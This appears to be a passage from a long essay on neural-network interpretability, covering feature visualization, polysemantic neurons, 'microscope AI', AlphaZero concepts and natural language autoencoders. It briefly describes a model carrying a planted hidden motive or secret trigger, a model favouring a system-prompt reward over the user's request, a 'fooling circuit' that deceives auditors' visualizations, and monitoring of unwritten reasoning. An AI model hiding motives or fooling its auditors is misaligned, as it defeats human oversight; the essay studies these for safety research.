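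Zimmermann and colleagues got their most worrying result by slightly changing the questions. The two new photographs had been the ones that activated a unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, they instead took the photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations and the corresponding low end. Scores with photographs dropped sharply, and scores with feature visualizations fell almost to chance. People had learned what drives a unit to its extreme but little about the rest of its behaviour.

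Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a feature visualization can also be completely wrong. They built a small "fooling circuit" into InceptionV1. It uses a neuron $F$ that responds to feathers, a neuron $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and a classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image in the process of feature visualization. With a very large constant $k$, one can write the circuit as

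$$A=\mathrm{ReLU}(D-kE)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(F-k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$, so the new neuron responds to feathers. During feature visualization, the second term is zero, so the optimization produces a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer and could make the visualizations show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method, which needs no classifier, made the visualizations of all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

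The trick works because optimized images are easy to tell from photographs. Few people would build such a network, except perhaps to deceive an auditor, but ordinary networks also process the two kinds of image very differently. Geirhos and colleagues found this by comparing the units that a visualization of a class activates with the units that photographs of the same class activate. They also proved that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network's structure, though they still consider it useful for exploration.

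Neurons may also have been the wrong thing to visualize. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared single neurons with directions that a second algorithm had extracted from the whole layer. People found the extracted directions easier to interpret, especially in the deepest layers.

### Structure in the picture and structure in the network

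In a 2024 note, *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn defended looking at networks without a statistical test for every observation. They argue that an observation sometimes has so much structure that it must reflect something in the object being studied, not an artefact of the measurement or anything else, even if nobody yet understands what. They call this the signal of structure. The curve circuit is a good candidate because its weights rotate with the orientation of the curves, and nothing in the method of reading weights would produce that pattern.

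*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to be less confident. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The neuroscientists had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from interpretability. Several popular methods, including some that intervene on the network to test causes, produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing.

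Random networks directly challenge the words "any other source", because they preserve much of the structure already present in images and text, as the untrained MNIST network did. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

This objection is stronger against maps and lists of features than against the curve circuit. Random weights would not show the rotating pattern, and anyone can check this by looking at them. So the signal of structure can be good evidence, but researchers need to compare it with an untrained network before they can rule out the other sources. A person's sense that a picture looks meaningful can't replace that comparison.

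### Were the neurons tangled?

*Zoom In* also described polysemantic neurons, which appear to respond to several unrelated things, as the main obstacle to its programme. One neuron in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recounts that such neurons held back the original circuits project, because a weight has no clear meaning if the neuron it comes from has none.

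The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart. Reading along one direction gives 1 for its own feature and −0.5 for each of the others, and ReLU turns the −0.5 values into 0. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. *Zoom In* gave the example of a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its information over several dog detectors in the next layer.

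If superposition is the problem, researchers have to recover the features before they can study circuits. From 2023, many used sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, and studied those directions instead of individual neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and Olah had misread the evidence. No later neuron uses the combination of dog detectors to recover the car, so the network was not storing a car there. He now attributes the pattern to ordinary generalization and says he knows of no other published circuit of the right form. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, he also thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

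Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to faults in its architecture and says weak tools made them look worse. He trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

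For the language model Qwen3-32B, he counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks much of the apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons that start detecting additional patterns during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

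Cammarata himself says that these figures depend heavily on what counts as one job. The history of how "iy" led to "do it yourself" explains why the two share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron fire still has to work out which one caused it. The InceptionV1 result also comes from a modified network. When he retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy, although the neurons he followed had expanded to neighbouring subjects rather than random ones.

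In a more demanding test, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to only some groups of its neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups raised the model's prediction error, or loss, by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when passages that activated the neuron were compared with random text. In a text version of feature visualization, the agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

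This partly answers Zimmermann's objection that people understand only a unit's extremes. If the model barely needs the weak activations, failing to explain them matters less. But random text is easy to tell apart, like the most extreme photographs in the human tests, and text that almost fits would make a more informative comparison. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

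In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, asked what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what activates it. They describe a neuron in a Llama model that fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the fourth Gospel's author. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts involved many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

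In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons selected in this way to detect harmful text. The neurons generally worked better than keyword search, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better than both. Using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods did.

Other researchers doubt that any of this changes much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty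 of Interpretability* (2026), by the blogger testingthewaters, points out that safety researchers mostly want to predict behaviour in unexpected situations, so results also depend on which prompts they test.

The most concrete reply comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which reports how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's figure, that its model keeps 7.8% of its active neurons, also leaves out a group of neurons that the model uses for every token. Including that group raises the figure to about 18% under Goodfire's rule. Even if each neuron had a short, accurate description, a person could not read 286,000 of them to explain one token,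 so understanding larger models would still require some way to summarize what their neurons do together.

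## Using networks to extend human understanding

Olah's second thesis is that people can learn about data from a network trained on it. In *Visualizing Representations* he compares a trained network to a telescope. People can learn something about telescopes by watching how one magnifies the sky, but what they learn about the stars is more remarkable. He thinks a picture of a network's representation likewise reveals at least as much about the data as about the network.

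Olah's argument starts from Richard Hamming's suggestion that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are odours that dogs can smell and people cannot, because evolution may have limited the brain as well as the nose. Bret Victor replied that people can build tools for thinking such thoughts, as they already build instruments for detecting what they cannot sense. One of his examples was a microphone connected to an oscilloscope, which turns ultrasound into a line on a screen.

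Olah notes that light reaches the eye as a mass of raw data, which specialized pathways in the brain turn into a scene that seems simple. People have no such pathways for a whole library or for the particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Sensors already record the collisions, so the difficulty is getting the data to the brain in a usable form.

Olah considers two older ways of doing this. One is to project the data into an existing sense. This works for microscopes, because small things look much like large ones, but he compares doing it with most data to keeping only the average colour of a photograph. The other is to describe the data in symbols, such as statistical means and covariances, which he compares to describing clouds as ovals. Deep learning offers a third way, because a trained network has already turned the raw data into a simpler representation. With a good interface,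 the network could become an instrument like Victor's.

The analogy supports a slightly weaker claim than Hamming's phrase suggests. An oscilloscope lets people reason about ultrasound, but not hear it. Similarly, a network might let people reason about a structure they still cannot picture, which would be valuable.

### The map of Wikipedia

Olah's main example is a map of the English Wikipedia. His Google colleagues Andrew Dai, Quoc Le and Greg Corrado had trained a network to predict which words occur in an article, and it learned a vector for each article. Articles with similar content got similar vectors. Olah used t-SNE to arrange a random sample of the articles on a plane.

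Sport, music, films, species and science took up much of the map. The size of the sports region surprised Olah until he realized that athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles. Smaller clusters included tennis, Bollywood films and human proteins.

A t-SNE map is a poor guide to the size of a cluster, so counting the articles would be better evidence than the area they cover. Wikipedia's own categories would make the count difficult, because they place every human being under applied ethics, through a chain that runs from people to personhood to issues in ethics. The map groups articles by their words instead of by the editors' categories, but Olah called it a proof of concept and was not sure that it was terribly useful.

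His other example measures the gender associations of words, which English speakers know only vaguely. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a direction in a word embedding, and Olah looked for the words furthest along it in each direction. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the masculine end had words about the military, leadership and sport, and the feminine end had words about childbirth, romance and healthcare. He cautioned that this reflects how a culture writes and that another collection of texts would give different results. He hoped sociologists could use the method.

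The weak step is the claim that a representation that is simpler for the network is also simpler for people. Training a classifier, for instance, only optimizes a hidden layer to produce representations that the output layer can classify more easily. Olah admits that learned representations aren't optimized for the human brain and that he has no idea how one would do that or what it would mean, whereas the makers of telescopes knew what an eye needs.

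Visualizations can also be hard to check. Olah observes that a scratch on a telescope's lens is easy to see, but that is because people have some idea of what the sky should look like. On the map of Wikipedia, a reader who doubts a cluster can click on its points and read the articles. With data that nobody can read, it would be much harder to tell a discovery from a flaw in the tool.

### Instruments to think with

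Carter and Nielsen developed a similar idea in their 2017 Distill article, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*. They do not cite Olah's essay, and the documented influence is from Nielsen's notes to Olah. Carter and Nielsen thank Victor for conversations.

One of their examples is a tool for designing fonts. A picture of a letter with 64 by 64 pixels contains 4,096 numbers. A network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce such a picture from just 40 numbers, called latent variables, so each font has a short vector $z$. To build a control for boldness, a user picks some bold fonts and some that are not bold. The tool averages the vectors in each group and subtracts:

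$$b=\bar z_{\text{bold}}-\bar z_{\text{not bold}},\qquad z_{\text{new}}=z+tb$$

The slider sets $t$. With two latent variables instead of 40, the bold fonts might average (3, 1) and the others (1, 0), so $b$ is (2, 1). Moving a font at (0, 4) halfway along $b$ takes it to (1, 4.5), and the network draws the letter for that point. (In the actual model all the vectors have the same length, so the addition is slightly more complicated.)

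When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it lowers the bar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the hole open, whereas simply thickening the lines would soon fill it. Professional designers often do the same because it makes the letter easier to read. The network learned this rule from the fonts, without anyone programming it.

Carter and Nielsen distinguish two uses of such a system. People can give it a problem and take the answer, or they can learn its operations and begin to think with them, as they do with algebra and maps. Carter and Nielsen care most about the second use, but the font tool is only weak evidence for it, because a user can drag the slider and get a good bold A without noticing the hole. They acknowledge that the principle remains implicit in the model and that a better interface would make it explicit. They also demonstrate their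 tools but don't measure what users learned.

The tool also has flaws. Strong bolding roughens the edges of letters, and many generated fonts lack the tail of the Q. In some models of faces, adding a smile also makes the face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. People spot these faults easily because they know what letters and faces look like.

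### Learning from a model instead of letting it act

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's account of Olah's thinking, quotes the telescope passage at length to explain "microscope AI", a proposal for AI safety. Developers would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and let people use that knowledge to decide what to do. The model itself would never act in the world. With Google Translate, for example, the goal would be to access everything the system has implicitly learned about languages, rather than to get translations.

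In a comment, Olah called the account pretty accurate but declined credit for the idea's novelty. He said Carter and Nielsen's thinking had deeply influenced it and that Cammarata had coined the term. In another comment, he called his early focus on dimensionality reduction one of his dead ends. So by 2019 he still held the telescope idea but no longer relied on the method behind the map of Wikipedia.

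Microscopes are attractive for safety because a system that only predicts has fewer ways to cause harm than one that pursues goals. Commenters pointed out that developers still have to train the microscope, and Steven Byrnes considered it an open question whether there is any safe way to train a sufficiently capable one. Olah thought microscopes would probably lose out commercially to systems that act, and he ranked them last of the four ways interpretability might help with safety.

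Olah expected networks to become easier to interpret as they approached human ability, because their concepts would become clearer, and then harder again as their concepts became alien. But a network is most valuable as a microscope when it has learned something people don't know, which is when he expected interpretation to become harder. He hoped that people could still grasp alien concepts with enough effort.

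The game of Go seemed a natural place to look for examples. Daniel Filan, reviewing the post a year or so later, noted that players had learned a lot from strong programs' moves and estimates of who was winning. As far as he knew, they had learned nothing new from looking inside the programs. He could not tell whether this was because nobody had tried hard enough.

### Teaching grandmasters

The best direct test so far used chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In a 2025 study in the journal PNAS, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that grandmasters could learn.

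AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared positions from the continuation it preferred with positions from continuations it rejected. If $h_t^+$ and $h_t^-$ are the activation vectors for a pair of such positions, they looked for a direction $v$ that satisfies

$$v\cdot h_t^+\ge v\cdot h_t^-$$

for every pair. Many directions may do so, and they chose the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. This direction is a candidate for a concept that guides AlphaZero's choice.

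The researchers then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. They counted a concept as new if they could express its direction better with patterns from AlphaZero's own games than with patterns from human games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of that kind.

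Four grandmasters first solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the final puzzles than on the first ones, though some improved much more than others.

This is encouraging, but four players is a small sample. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse by chance, all four would have improved one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in positions chosen some other way. The players may have become used to the style of the puzzles, or learned from good moves as Go players do, without any help from the activations. The study measured success by agreement with AlphaZero, which is reasonable given its strength but does not show that the players understood the concept as AlphaZero represents it.

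The study makes it plausible that a network's internals can guide the teaching of experts, but it offers much less evidence about the concepts that were filtered out. If a weaker network could not learn a concept from examples, people might not be able to either, and those may be the alien concepts that Olah worried about.

### From pictures to words

The grandmasters learned from examples, without a description of the concept in words. With language models, researchers have tried to get the description directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that turns an activation vector into a few short paragraphs of English. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

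- The verbalizer receives an activation vector $h$ in the place where its prompt would normally have a word, and writes an explanation $z$.
- The reconstructor receives only $z$ and tries to rebuild $h$.

Nobody knows the correct explanation of an activation, so the researchers score the round trip instead. The reconstruction loss is the average squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one:

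$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

Here $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the original vectors as targets. The verbalizer uses reinforcement learning, in which it tries out explanations and training makes those with a smaller loss more likely.

To make the loss easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues convert it into the fraction of variance explained, where $\bar h$ is the average activation vector:

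$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal L}{\mathbb E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.7.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries of text that another Claude model wrote, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

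A high score does not guarantee a readable or true explanation, since the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to get most of its information from the ordinary meaning of the text.

They also tested whether an explanation describes something that affects the model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model usually finished the second line with "rabbit". The explanation for the line break between the two already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors,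 $\Delta$, gave them a direction in which to push the original activation:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\alpha\|h\|\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat.

Adding a vector made from text about mice might make the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward. Steering with the difference made odd answers more common, although the edit included no instruction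 to give them. But the model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of Opus.

The most serious fault of NLAs is confabulation. One explanation of the rabbit couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. Another named a specific historical source when the passage only discussed Korean historical records in general. The explanations were right more often about a text's theme than about its details, and claims that recurred at several nearby words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved.

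Readers can catch these errors by checking the original text, but they can't check a statement about the model's internal state that way, so NLAs bring back the problem of the scratched lens. Independent evidence can help, as it did when an early version of Opus answered an English message in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

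Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a test with a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, an AI agent that used natural language autoencoders found the motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

### What words leave out

Olah's 2015 view that symbols lose too much was about simple statistics. A paragraph of English can express far more than a covariance, and the reconstruction score roughly measures what the paragraph still loses. At scores of 0.6–0.8, 20–40% of the variance remains unexplained. That percentage doesn't measure how much meaning is missing, because the size of a vector's component doesn't determine how much it matters.

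Some of what is missing may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot describe its own secret trigger, though other methods can detect it. They also note that NLAs currently reveal nothing about the geometry of a representation, which Olah's maps were meant to show.

Olah asked how to optimize a representation for people. NLAs offer a partial answer, which is to force the information through a language people already read. But their training rewards reconstruction rather than understanding, and their writing got worse as training went on.

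They also take a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Running it on every token becomes impractical beyond roughly 10,000 tokens. The Jacobian lens is an alternative that takes less compute. It uses a single linear map for each layer to read out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers, but it gives a list of tokens instead of an explanation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by filtering out noisy data.

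So far, this work has supported Olah's first thesis more than his second. The explanations mostly concern how a model represents text that people can already read. People seldom learn anything new about the world from them, as they might from a telescope or a chess lesson.

Safety is the main reason for that emphasis. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. The team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that is absent from a model's written reasoning and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

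Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may become a less effective way to supervise it. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly. Anthropic has used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment, but considers them impractical for large-scale monitoring during training.
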